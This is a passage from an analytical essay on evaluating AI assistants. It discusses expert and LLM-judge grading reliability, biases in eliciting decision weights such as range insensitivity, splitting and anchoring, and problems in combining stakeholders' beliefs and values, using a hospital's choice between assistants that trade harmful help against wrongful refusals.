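The 81.8 percent of variation that the statistical model leaves unexplained includes more than disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the case itself. Even if the physicians had agreed about every response, some responses would have met a criterion and others would not, and the model would have left that difference unexplained. Other reported figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians grading the same case disagreed about 22 percent of the time. For yes-or-no labels, the variance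 due to disagreement is half that rate, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 60 percent of the variation, and real differences between responses graded on the same criterion make up about 23 percent.

That is still a lot of disagreement among experts, but value-laden wording does not seem to explain much of it. By majority vote, three language models classed 70.3 percent of the criteria as normative, meaning that the criteria required an evaluation. The models' individual figures ranged from 71 to 91 percent, so even sorting criteria into facts and values is uncertain. Physicians disagreed more about criteria with more normative wording, but wording and length together explained only about 1 percent of the disagreement.

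Missing context and ambiguous phrasing in the conversation had a clearer effect. They multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, though they too explained only about 3 percent of the disagreement. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate differences in values from slips the physician would have corrected on a second reading.

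### Whether LLM judges keep criteria apart

A list of criteria helps only if the grader judges each one separately, instead of basing every score on a single overall impression. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four LLM judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) for their preference between answers, both overall and on five criteria. Across the models under test, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

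A model that writes better may also be right more often, so these correlations do not prove that the judges cared mainly about style. An experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence. Rewriting one model's answers in a sarcastic tone lowered its score by 96 percent, while changing one important fact in each answer to make it wrong lowered the score by 13 percent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error was a single claim, but few people would choose those penalties deliberately.

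Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how far a judge's scores on the criteria explain its overall verdict. They fitted the regression

verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + β₃ × safety + β₄ × conciseness + β₅ × style + error

and a second version that allowed for curves and interactions. They then took the higher R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the regression explains.

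| Judge | R² |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10 to 0.13 |

A low R² means that the verdicts depend on something besides the five scores, which could be an unlisted consideration or inconsistency. But a high R² doesn't show that the judge scored the criteria separately, because a judge that copied one impression onto every line would get an R² of 1. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, which suggests such copying. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the numbers considerably but left the ranking of the models the same.

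The final ranking alone does not show the problem. The benchmark in this study converts the judges' verdicts into chess-style ratings, and after that conversion the criteria explain almost all the variation (R² = 0.998).

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) used the same four judges and cites the same range, 0.10 to 0.74. It treats the unexplained part as bias, although the regression can't distinguish bias from inconsistency. All four judges are now old, and current models may separate the criteria better.

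Newer work gives some reason for caution. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, LLM judges agreed closely when scoring defense but much less when scoring harm. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), language models answered questionnaires as if they were survey respondents, and their answers merged traits that people's answers keep distinct. Answering a survey differs from judging, but the failure is much the same.

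Agreement with human graders does not settle whether performance can be scored without value judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas note that GPT-4.1 agreed with HealthBench's physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. But *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that methods that did not assess the quality being judged could reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets. A more direct check is to change one attribute of an answer, for example by inserting a false dose, and see whether the correctness score falls while the style score stays the same.

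### Fixing definitions and hiding weights

An evaluator can test how separate scoring is from weighting by giving the same 100 answers and the same definitions to graders who disagree strongly about how much harmful help matters. If the graders count the same number of harmful answers, their disagreement about values isn't affecting the scores. If those who think harmful help matters more count twice as many, the definitions leave too much to the graders' judgment.

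The people who set the weights should also settle the definitions, the sample and the cutoffs before anyone sees results. Douglas points out that when an expert follows a rigid procedure, the need for judgment only moves to whoever designed the procedure. That is still an improvement, because the designers don't yet know which system their choices will favor. A tester who classifies questions about lethal doses as harmful after seeing the results is also choosing to rank A above B.

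Graders should not know the weights or which system wrote an answer. If harmful help counts for half the total and two systems are close, a grader who knows this can pick the winner by how she marks a few doubtful answers. Inductive risk complicates the rule, since a grader who chooses her own cutoff needs to know how serious the mistakes would be. She can avoid the problem by reporting probabilities or applying a cutoff that the stakeholders chose in advance. The weights are easier to hide from an LLM judge, because the evaluator can leave them out of its prompt.

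When individual requests and grades are safe to release, publishing them lets others replace choices they reject. A hospital that considers the ten questions about lethal doses legitimate could move them back and recover the original rates without running another test.

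## How elicited weights go wrong

A hospital can check a tester's grades by reading the answers the tester graded, but it can't check the administrator's weights directly, because what she says and does is the only evidence of what she wants. Since the 1970s, psychologists and decision analysts have tested such weights indirectly, by changing a detail of the question that shouldn't matter, such as its units or the number of lines on a list. People's weights often change as a result.

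### Ignoring the range

Suppose another company enters an assistant that nobody would buy, which fulfills 20 percent of harmful requests, so the analyst widens the range for harmful help from 10–0 percent to 20–0 percent. The administrator's preferences haven't changed, but the swing in harmful help is now twice as large, so with linear value functions her weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 should become 0.667, 0.2 and 0.133. On the new range, A's 2 percent has a value of 0.9 and B's 6 percent a value of 0.7. With the new weights, A still wins, by 0.733 to 0.693. If she keeps her old weights, adding the new assistant changes the winner to B, by 0.69 to 0.65.

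People who adjust their weights too little in this situation show range insensitivity. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two ways of eliciting weights and found too little adjustment in both, though less of a problem when they estimated the weights by regression than when people gave importance ratios directly. They also devised an index to measure it. If the odds of a weight w are w / (1 − w), the range sensitivity index is

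RSI = (odds of the new weight − odds of the old weight) / (odds of the correct weight − odds of the old weight)

The index is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for no adjustment. The administrator's old weight on harmful help has odds of 1, and the correct new weight has odds of 2. If she raises the weight only to 0.55, the odds are 1.22 and her index is 0.22.

In this example, A stays ahead of B only if her index is above 0.4. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the published values of this index, and the average in von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments was 0.34. Someone with that index would choose the wrong assistant by her own standards.

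The elicitation method makes a large difference. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared direct importance ratings, swing weights and tradeoff questions in two experiments. In one task, people weighed starting salary against vacation days in a job offer, with the shortest and longest vacations differing by either 10 or 20 days. The table applies Fischer's indexes, as Monat reports them, to the wider range for harmful help.

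| How people gave weights | Index | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct adjustment | 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Tradeoff questions | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Swing weights | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Direct importance ratings | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| No adjustment | 0 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Nobody has shown that people adjust their weights to the range of harmful answers as they do for vacation days. But the order of the methods makes sense, because tradeoff questions require people to use the range, while rating "importance" gives them no reason to consider it.

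The same insensitivity appears when people put a price on safety. In *Measuring value tradeoffs*, Baron (2000) cites a survey in which people would pay only 20 percent more for a car safety device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 people than for one that prevented 4. In another study he describes, people said how much of their life expectancy they would give up to avoid a treatment that might cause impotence. Their answers were much the same over a wide range of probabilities, even when the risk doubled from 40 to 80 percent.

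Baron found a related problem with the overall size of the numbers. He asked 53 people to compare savings in money with savings in travel time when buying a CD player or a television. They valued an hour at about $16 when comparing $10 off a CD player with an hour's travel, and at about $56 when comparing $60 off a television with half an hour's travel. People seem to judge a saving partly as a share of the price. An analyst should therefore expect different answers to "halves the rate of harmful help" and "prevents two harmful answers per hundred", even when both describe a fall from 4 to 2 percent.

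The usual remedy is to name the range in every question. Fischer's results support this, but it doesn't always work. Monat had about 42 students and staff choose among three cars whose prices differed by only $200, using both swing weights and a method that asked for importance without ranges. The people who ranked the cars differently under the two methods had seen the $200 range but hardly used it. Their median weight for the $200 swing was 0.33, barely less than the 0.36 they gave to price in general, on scales that typically ran over $10,000.

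Monat lets people keep their general importance weights and changes the scales instead. Each person names a terrible price and an excellent one, and those become the ends of the scale whichever cars are for sale. With these "global" scales, nobody ranked the cheapest car above a slightly better one that cost $100 more, whereas 14 percent did with swing weights. But Monat decided which ranking was correct, and a buyer could reasonably prefer to save the $100. People's terrible prices also ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, so the same importance weight could put very different values on a dollar. The method works only if people already have those prices in mind when they say how important price is, which Monat admits nobody has confirmed.

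Part of the proposal is still useful. An analyst can set the range for harmful help at 10–0 percent before seeing any systems, ask for swing weights on that range, and keep the range when a worse assistant is added. An assistant that fulfills 20 percent of harmful requests gets a value of −1, and the administrator never has to adjust anything.

### Splitting an attribute in two

Suppose the analyst replaces "legitimate requests refused" with two lines, one for medical questions and one for legal questions, and each assistant refuses medical questions as often as legal ones. Together the two lines should get the 30 points that refusals had before, against 50 for harmful help and 20 for errors. If the administrator gives them 24 points each, refusals get 48 of 118 points, and B scores 0.58 to A's 0.54. B comes out ahead whenever the two lines get more than 20 points each.

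Dividing an attribute into parts can change the weights people give, an effect decision analysts call the splitting bias. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed five experiments on the bias, and all five found it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether training would help local residents and students who were weighing the effects of regulating a lake and river. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the bias appeared even among people instructed to avoid it, and some of the students treated the task as an exercise in arithmetic.

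A similar effect occurs in gambles for real money. Guhling and Römeis (2026) found in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk* that listing one winning event as two separate events raised the share of people choosing the favored option by about 19.5 percentage points. Further splits produced smaller increases.

One explanation is that people start by giving every attribute the same weight and then adjust too little. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, based a statistical correction on this idea. They asked employees of an electric utility to weigh economic and environmental attributes twice, once all together and once in groups, and used both sets of answers to estimate how far people had moved from equal weights.

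A simplified version shows how such a correction can work. Suppose the administrator's true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the weights she states move only 60 percent of the way from equal weights toward them. With three lines, she starts at 0.333 each and states weights of 0.433, 0.313 and 0.253, so A wins. If refusals are split into two lines, she starts at 0.25 each and gives those two lines 0.38 in total, so B wins.

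An analyst with both sets of answers can remove the effect of starting from equal weights. Refusals make up a third of the first list and half of the second, a difference of 0.167. The respondent's stated weight for refusals rose by 0.067, which is 40 percent of that difference, so 40 percent of each answer comes from the equal starting point. Removing that influence gives refusals a weight of 0.3 in both cases.

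Jacobi and Hobbs found that the employees' answers fit this explanation, but nobody knew the employees' real weights, so the study can't show that the corrected weights were closer to them. The correction also assumes that splitting an attribute shifts everyone's weights in the same direction. Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998) looked at individuals instead of averages and found that splitting an attribute lowered its weight for some people and raised it for others. Applying an average correction to one administrator might therefore make her weights worse, so an analyst should at least show her the result before using it.

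Grouping attributes under headings creates the opposite problem. Marttunen and colleagues took 23 of 61 published environmental and energy decisions, all with groups of unequal size, and compared the weights of attributes in the largest and smallest groups. In 71 percent of 103 sets of weights, attributes in the smallest group had more weight on average. In about a third, the two groups had nearly the same total weight, as if people had weighted the headings without considering how many attributes each one covered. If two headings each get a weight of 0.5, split evenly among their attributes, each attribute gets 0.25 under a heading that covers two and 0.10 under a heading that covers five.

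Some of those people may have cared more about the attributes in the small groups. Marttunen and colleagues also found little sign that people weighted all their main objectives equally, since the highest weight averaged 0.43 and the lowest 0.15. This counts against the idea that people stay at equal weights, but it is consistent with Jacobi and Hobbs's idea that people start with equal weights and adjust them too little.

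An evaluator who suspects either bias can ask for the weights twice, once in a single list and once under headings. If the administrator gives refusals a weight of 0.4 in one version and 0.25 in the other, she needs to say which is closer to what she thinks.

### Different methods, different weights

Methods that should recover the same weights often don't. Pöyhönen's explanation is that people decide on an order and then pick convenient numbers to express it. In the SMART method, which starts by giving the least important attribute 10 points, a person might give four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70. In swing weighting, which starts by giving the most important attribute 100 points, the same person might give them 70, 80, 90 and 100. The order is the same, but when the points are scaled to sum to 1, the top attribute's weight is 0.50 under SMART and 0.29 under swing weighting.

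Verbal ratings cause the same trouble. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, "strongly more important" normally counts as a ratio of 5 to 1. Pöyhönen also used an alternative scale on which the same phrase counted as 2.33 to 1. People used the phrase almost as often on both scales, in 22 percent of comparisons on the first and 18 percent on the second. If they had a ratio in mind, they would have switched to other phrases. For two attributes, the phrase gives the more important one a weight of 0.83 or 0.70, depending on a scale that the person answering may never have thought about.

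The evidence on other methods is less consistent. Fischer found that tradeoff questions gave the most important attribute more weight than ratings or swing weights did. But Marttunen and colleagues cite a later paper in which Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found no difference among direct ratings, swing weights and tradeoffs, although the Analytic Hierarchy Process spread the weights more widely. When two methods disagree, we can't tell which is right without evidence of what people want beyond these comparisons.

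A person's choices can sometimes provide that evidence. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had people convey their preferences to an AI system either by writing a prompt or by making choices. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as the prompt did. People also misjudged which approach worked better and often picked the less accurate one. The administrator's confidence in a method is therefore a poor reason to use it. She could check her stated weights with little effort by choosing between a few pairs of real assistants.

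### Starting points

In a tradeoff question, the analyst chooses which attribute the person adjusts. In theory the choice makes no difference. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested this with 336 people from six European countries, who compared apartments by rent, distance to work and distance to the shops.

In the first version, people adjusted their most important attribute, usually rent. They might compare an apartment with the worst rent and the best distance from work to one with the worst distance, and lower the second apartment's rent until the two seemed equally good. In the second version, they adjusted the other attributes to match a change from worst to best in the least important one. Each version produced a set of weights for each person.

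| | Most important | Middle | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the most important attribute | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Matching the least important attribute | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both combined | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, a tendency to start from a given number and move too little. People begin at the worst level and stop before they have improved it enough. A small improvement then appears worth a full swing on the other attribute, so the adjusted attribute seems more valuable than it is.

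The error can change which assistant is chosen. Suppose the administrator is asked how far the refusal rate must fall to match a full swing on errors. She should lower it from 20 percent to about 6.7 percent, but she stops at 10 percent. If she compares harmful help with errors correctly, refusals then get 80 percent of the weight of harmful help instead of 60 percent, and A and B tie.

Sun and colleagues simulated 100 sets of five apartments and ranked each set with both versions of each person's weights. The average rank correlation was 0.69, so about 15 percent of apartment pairs switched order.

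Sun and colleagues recommend asking both kinds of question and finding the weights that best fit all the answers. For the two more important attributes, the combined weights lay between the weights from each kind of question alone, which they take as evidence that the method reduces the bias. But a compromise between two sets of answers will usually lie between them, whether or not it is nearer the truth. With only three attributes, the formula also forces the lowest weight to equal one of the original weights. The experiment gives good evidence that the starting attribute matters, but much weaker evidence that combining the answers reduces the bias.

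Anchoring may not be the only cause either, because people may avoid very small ratios wherever they start. One participant's answers made distance to the shops worth a quarter as much as rent and half as much as distance to work. This implies that distance to work was worth half as much as rent, but when asked directly, the participant put it at 42 percent. Baron found the same pattern when people compared illnesses. They rated a mild condition higher against a very serious one than their comparisons of each with an intermediate condition implied.

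The questions used to draw value functions have a similar weakness. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025) reports an experiment with 320 people in which the analyst's starting point changed which point in a range they judged to be halfway in value. Giving a second starting point from the opposite direction, or giving none, reduced the effect. An analyst could avoid suggesting a starting figure when asking the administrator which refusal rate lies halfway in value between 20 percent and zero.

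### The units of the answer

Scale compatibility is the tendency to give an attribute more weight when the answer has to be in its units. Someone who must answer in dollars, for example, thinks more about money. Similarly, the administrator might give wrongful refusals more weight when the analyst asks "How many more refusals would you accept?" than when the analyst asks for a number of harmful answers.

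Baron's experiment with the CD player offers some evidence that the weight people give to time depends on the unit they answer in. Some questions asked how much people would pay to shorten a trip by an hour, and others asked how long they would travel to save $20. On average, the answers in dollars implied that an hour was worth about $16, and the answers in travel time implied about $40. Scale compatibility predicts this difference, because time counts for more when people answer in time. However, Baron writes that time was worth more when people answered in money, which contradicts these averages, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. The averages could also arise because people are reluctant to give up much of whatever they are asked to give up.

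An analyst can check for either effect by asking the question in both directions. If the administrator would accept ten more refusals to prevent three harmful answers, she should also accept three more harmful answers to prevent ten refusals. If she doesn't, the analyst can discuss both exchange rates with her instead of relying on one that depends on the wording.

### Values people won't trade

When asked how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, some people say that no number is. Psychologists, including Baron, call such commitments "protected values", and Philip Tetlock calls the exchanges people find offensive "taboo tradeoffs". Marttunen and colleagues, who cite both, add that people with protected values are probably less sensitive to consequences. Someone who thinks any harmful answer is intolerable may give the same reply whether one answer in a hundred is harmful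 or one in a million.

The analyst shouldn't turn this into a weight of 1 for harmful help and zero for everything else. Under those weights, an assistant that refused every request would get a perfect score. The person may want a limit on harmful help, which the evaluator can apply before adding up scores, and may still care about refusals among the assistants that meet it. The analyst can find out by asking the person to compare two assistants that are equally safe but refuse at different rates.

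Sometimes the wording of a question makes it hard to elicit weights. Monat suggests that people resist lowering the weight of something like safety because it sounds as if safety has become less important. If every bridge design far exceeds the safety standard, small differences in safety should carry little weight in choosing a design, even though safety still matters greatly. Someone who refuses to say how much "safety" is worth may be willing to compare two fewer harmful answers with ten fewer refusals.

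Protected values are difficult to detect from weights alone. In 31 of the cases Marttunen and colleagues studied, environmental objectives had an average weight of 0.38 and economic ones 0.22. Protected values might explain the difference, but so might the choice of participants, few of whom would have had to pay for the projects, or costs that varied little between the options. In one wind-farm study, a stakeholder gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in cost. That weight could reflect a deeply held view about local consent or a failure to consider the range.

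### Answers that change

Analysts usually ask for weights only once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a test of this practice. In ten sessions over two weeks, people answered the same questions about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Only the order of the questions changed. If people's answers vary under those conditions, an AI tool trained on one session may learn a passing mood along with a moral view.

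Even a small change in a stated weight can change which assistant the hospital buys. On the original ranges, the administrator's break-even weight on harmful help was 0.41 when the other two weights kept their proportions. If she says 0.5 on Monday and 0.4 on Thursday, her choice switches from A to a different assistant. An analyst who asked only on Monday would report her choice of A as settled.

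Repeating the questions also helps distinguish indecision from a change of mind. If her answers scatter between 0.4 and 0.5 for two weeks, she probably has no more precise view. If she moves to 0.4 after meeting the nurses and stays there, the later answer should probably replace the earlier one, since averaging the two would produce a weight she never held.

### Whether the weights exist before the question

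All these results fit a more radical explanation, which the psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff helped develop. When a question is unfamiliar, people often have no existing preference to report, so they construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. The administrator knows she dislikes both harmful answers and wrongful refusals, but she may have had no opinion about how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer until the analyst asked.

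*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. It argues that researchers have worked hard on combining those judgments but have hardly asked whether they are preferences at all. The argument also applies to benchmarks and ratings of harm, where people readily answer questions they have no opinion on.

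*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that AI systems help form the preferences that developers then use to judge them. A nurse who has worked with a cautious assistant for a year may now see frequent refusals as normal. If the hospital asks her for weights, her tolerance of refusals comes partly from the assistant being evaluated.

This objection changes what it means to call a weight wrong. If the administrator had no weight before the interview, the analyst can't have failed to discover it. But her answers can still contradict one another, as they do if she prefers A on one range and B on another when nothing about A, B or her aims has changed. The contradiction shows that at least one answer has to change, but not which one.

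Decision analysts reply that an interview can help people form a view they are willing to defend. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whom Baron quotes, observed that people usually feel less sure of some of their answers than others. When answers conflict, the analyst points this out, and people revise the ones they care least about.

Baron asked 58 people to compare the severity of health conditions, such as partial deafness, deafness in one ear and total deafness. If the first is 20 percent as bad as the second, and the second is 50 percent as bad as the third, the first should be 10 percent as bad as the third. When people judged each pair directly and separately, their figure for the first condition compared with the third averaged about 78 percent higher than their other two answers implied. When they saw the three questions together and answered again, the excess fell to about 20 percent.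 When they also saw one way to make the answers agree, which they were free to ignore, it fell to about 10 percent.

The suggested answers may have anchored people's responses, so the last improvement is weak evidence. The larger improvement came without any suggested answers, but people were also answering for the second time.

Another of Baron's experiments has a better standard of comparison. He asked 63 people to compare a side effect of cancer treatment with a worse one, then to repeat the comparison with half the chance or half the duration of the milder effect. If people value time and probability in proportion, the second answer should be half the first. Before revision, it was too high by an average of 2.6 percentage points. A program then made people revise their answers until they were consistent, but let them choose which to change, and the average excess fell to 0.5 points. The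 program had not given them the halving standard, so this is some evidence that revision improved their judgments as well as making them consistent.

Neither experiment shows that people would keep their revised answers a month later, or that the analyst had no influence on which answers they gave up. The administrator should therefore see what her revised weights imply for particular assistants and be able to reject the weights. Pöyhönen reports that learning how the method works can reduce some of the biases, but the groups in those experiments were small.

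### Intervals instead of single weights

If the administrator's view is vague, a single weight makes it look more precise than it is. Pöyhönen describes preference programming methods, in which people give a range of possible weights and narrow it only until one option comes out ahead. A group can use these methods to include everyone's opinion without first agreeing on a number. In an experiment with groups discussing traffic plans, Pöyhönen found that the methods helped structure the conversation, but didn't test whether they led to better choices.

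Suppose the administrator keeps the original ranges and gives the swing in harmful help 100 points, the swing in refusals 50 to 70, and the swing in errors 30 to 50. A beats B for every combination of these weights, so the analyst can stop asking. If she allows refusals up to 80 points, B wins for some combinations, and the analyst only needs to ask her whether refusals could really be worth that much. The splitting example gave refusals 48 points against 50 for harmful help, which is 96 on this scale and above both ranges, so the analyst would know that the split had changed the result.

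Intervals allow for vague weights, but they don't correct an error that shifts the whole interval. If the analyst widens the range for harmful help to 20–0 percent and the administrator keeps the same intervals, B beats A for every combination of weights within them except one extreme, where they tie. The correct intervals for the new range are 25 to 35 points for refusals and 15 to 25 for errors, and with those A always beats B.

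## Combining the judgments of several stakeholders

Suppose the hospital wants to count both the administrator's weights and her colleague's. The usual method is to average them. She gives harmful help a weight of 0.5, refusals 0.3 and errors 0.2, while he gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the averages are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With linear value functions, B scores 0.58, C 0.56 and A 0.54.

Because both accept the same performance scores, averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their totals. A's 0.54, for example, is halfway between her 0.60 and his 0.48. So if everyone on a panel ranks one assistant above another, the averaged weights will give the same order. Here the two people disagree, and B has the higher average total because his preference for B (0.14) is larger than her preference for A (0.06).

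But nobody has shown that 0.06 on her scale means the same as 0.06 on his. Making everyone's weights add up to 1 assumes that moving from the worst possible assistant to the best is worth the same to each person, and the result can depend on that assumption. If a third panel member shares the administrator's weights, the averages favor B over A by 0.567 to 0.560. If the analyst then widens the range for refusals from 0–20 percent to 0–60 percent and all three people adjust their weights correctly, nobody's own ranking changes, but the averages now favor A by 0.747 to 0.745. The colleague has less influence on the choice among the real assistants because more of his total now depends on refusal rates between 20 and 60 percent, which none of them has.

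Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the administrator claims weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, her and her colleague's average weight on harmful help is 0.45. That is just above the break-even weight of 0.44, so A wins.

### Five values and 1,649 people

An average hides the most when people's priorities differ in ways that cancel out. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, asked US adults how an AI assistant should choose between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. On average, the 1,649 people in the analysis gave about 0.20 to each value except equity, which got 0.16. But they differed widely in which value came first:

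| Value | People who put it first | Their average lead over the next value |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 0.079 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0.078 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 0.113 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0.154 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 0.203 |

The researchers looked for two profiles that would represent people better than one. The overall average describes neither group they found, since one has 0.31 on autonomy and 0.13 on safety, and the other has 0.09 on autonomy and 0.28 on safety.

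The study gave participants one scenario for each of the ten possible pairs of values and required them to choose between two responses. In the scenario for helpfulness against autonomy, a user with little in savings and no other job wants a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The assistant can either go through the user's finances and job prospects before writing anything, or simply write the letter.

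Participants saw every scenario twice, with the order of the options reversed, and the researchers counted a choice only if the person picked the same value both times. On average, people were consistent on 79 percent of the pairs. They spent about nine seconds longer on the pairs where they switched, which suggests that they were torn rather than careless. A person's profile is the share of their counted choices that went to each value.

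This way of counting pushes profiles toward balance. Each value appears in only four of the ten pairs, so someone who answers every pair consistently can't give any value a weight of more than 0.4. A person who would sacrifice almost anything for safety gives it the same weight as a person who slightly prefers it each time.

The first priorities are also less clear-cut than they look. With at most ten counted choices, one value's lead over another is either zero or at least 0.1. An average lead of 0.079 therefore means that at least a fifth of the people in the safety group had safety tied with another value. The leads mostly grow down the study's list of values, as they would if ties went to whichever value was listed first. If ties were broken that way, 32.6 percent is too high for safety and 7.6 percent is too low for equity, though breaking them differently wouldn't produce agreement.

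These profiles are not the weights that the additive model requires, because the questions did not specify ranges. In the scenario that set safety against helpfulness, a user who has lost access to a psychiatrist asks for a schedule for coming off an antidepressant, and 57 percent of people who answered consistently chose the safer response. Many of them might choose differently if the drug were a mild painkiller, even if they cared just as much about safety. A hospital can't use these choices to work out how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.

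The choices often didn't fit any fixed order of the five values either. Of the 504 people who answered all ten pairs consistently, only 22.6 percent made choices that fit a single ranking, compared with 11.7 percent for random answers. The others' choices contained a cycle, such as safety over honesty, honesty over autonomy, and autonomy over safety. Mitic and colleagues conclude that people's tradeoffs depend on the scenario, and therefore use profiles instead of rankings. But if tradeoffs depend on the scenario, another ten scenarios might well have produced different profiles.

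### Disagreeing about facts as well

The administrator and her colleague agree about every measurement, but stakeholders often disagree, especially before anyone has tested the system. Averaging their expectations and their value weights separately can then produce a conclusion that all of them reject. This can happen because each person's total multiplies what they expect by how much they value it, and the average of several products need not equal the product of the averages.

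Suppose a parent and a novelist are assessing a content filter that nobody has tried. The parent wants a strict filter, the novelist wants a lenient one, and each is 90 percent sure that this filter will be the kind they want. Each assigns a value of 1 to the result they want, −1 to the other result, and 0.2 to having no filter.

| | Chance it is strict | Value if strict | Value if lenient | Total for the filter | Total for no filter |
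|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 90% | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Novelist | 10% | −1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Group, with averaged beliefs and values | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Both people want the filter, but the group rejects it.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that the trouble isn't specific to averaging. They considered groups that choose the option with the highest expected value and made these assumptions:

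- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and the group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If all the members hold the same beliefs, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option when every member prefers another.

A procedure can satisfy all three, whatever the members believe and want, only if the group adopts one particular member's probabilities and ignores everyone else's.

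The filter example shows why there is so little room for compromise. Let q be the group's probability that the filter is strict, and let λ be the weight the group gives to the parent's values. The group then values a strict filter at λ − (1 − λ), or 2λ − 1, and a lenient one at the opposite. The filter's expected value to the group is (2q − 1)(2λ − 1). Suppose both people now value having no filter at 0.79, which is higher than before. Both still prefer the filter, which they value at 0.8, so the group must value it above 0.79. If q stays between the members' own figures of 10 and 90 percent, that requires either q above 89.5 percent and λ above 99 percent, or q below 10.5 percent and λ below 1 percent. The group must therefore adopt almost exactly the parent's beliefs and values, or almost exactly the novelist's.

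The theorem is a problem for Adelman's division of labor, which combines facts and values separately, only if stakeholders disagree about the facts. His plan takes the facts from experts, so if every stakeholder accepts the experts' measurements, there is only one set of beliefs and nothing to average. A trial of the filter on a few hundred requests would show whether the parent or the novelist was wrong, and that person would probably stop supporting the filter. The theorem still matters for questions that no test can settle in time, such as how people will be using the system in five years.

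The group could also combine its members' whole verdicts instead of the parts. *Foundations for Group Decision Analysis* derives this approach from assumptions like those used for an individual's decisions. Each member analyzes the whole decision using their own list of events and consequences, and the group's total for an option is a weighted sum of the members' totals. The filter then wins by 0.8 to 0.2. The group never overrules a unanimous preference, but it must decide how much weight each person gets, and readers can't tell from the total of 0.8 that the parent and the novelist expect opposite things.

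### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a group has no obligation to respect unanimous agreement when its members reach the same choice from opposing beliefs and values. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to accept a free bridge to a richer neighbor. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away what they see as a backward way of life. The others value that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience without changing anything else. Everyone supports the bridge, but Mongin thinks an international organization should not treat this agreement as a reason to build it.

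Mongin argues that whoever decides for a group needs reasons, and that a preference is not in itself a reason. The reasons have to come from the members. When those reasons contradict one another, the decision maker has nothing to act on, even if the members all reach the same conclusion. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. He claims only that the agreement doesn't settle the matter, not that the group should do the opposite of what everyone wants.

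Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make the same point with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to dying and 0 to not fighting, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Each believes his own chance is that high, but they can't both be right.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the unanimity condition. A group has to follow its members' unanimous preference only when they also agree on the probabilities of everything the options depend on. This removes the impossibility. The restricted condition holds exactly when the group's values are a weighted sum of the members' values and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, where the probability weights add up to 1. The condition no longer covers the content filter, because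 the parent and the novelist disagree about how strict it will be. The group may give the filter a score of 0 and reject it.

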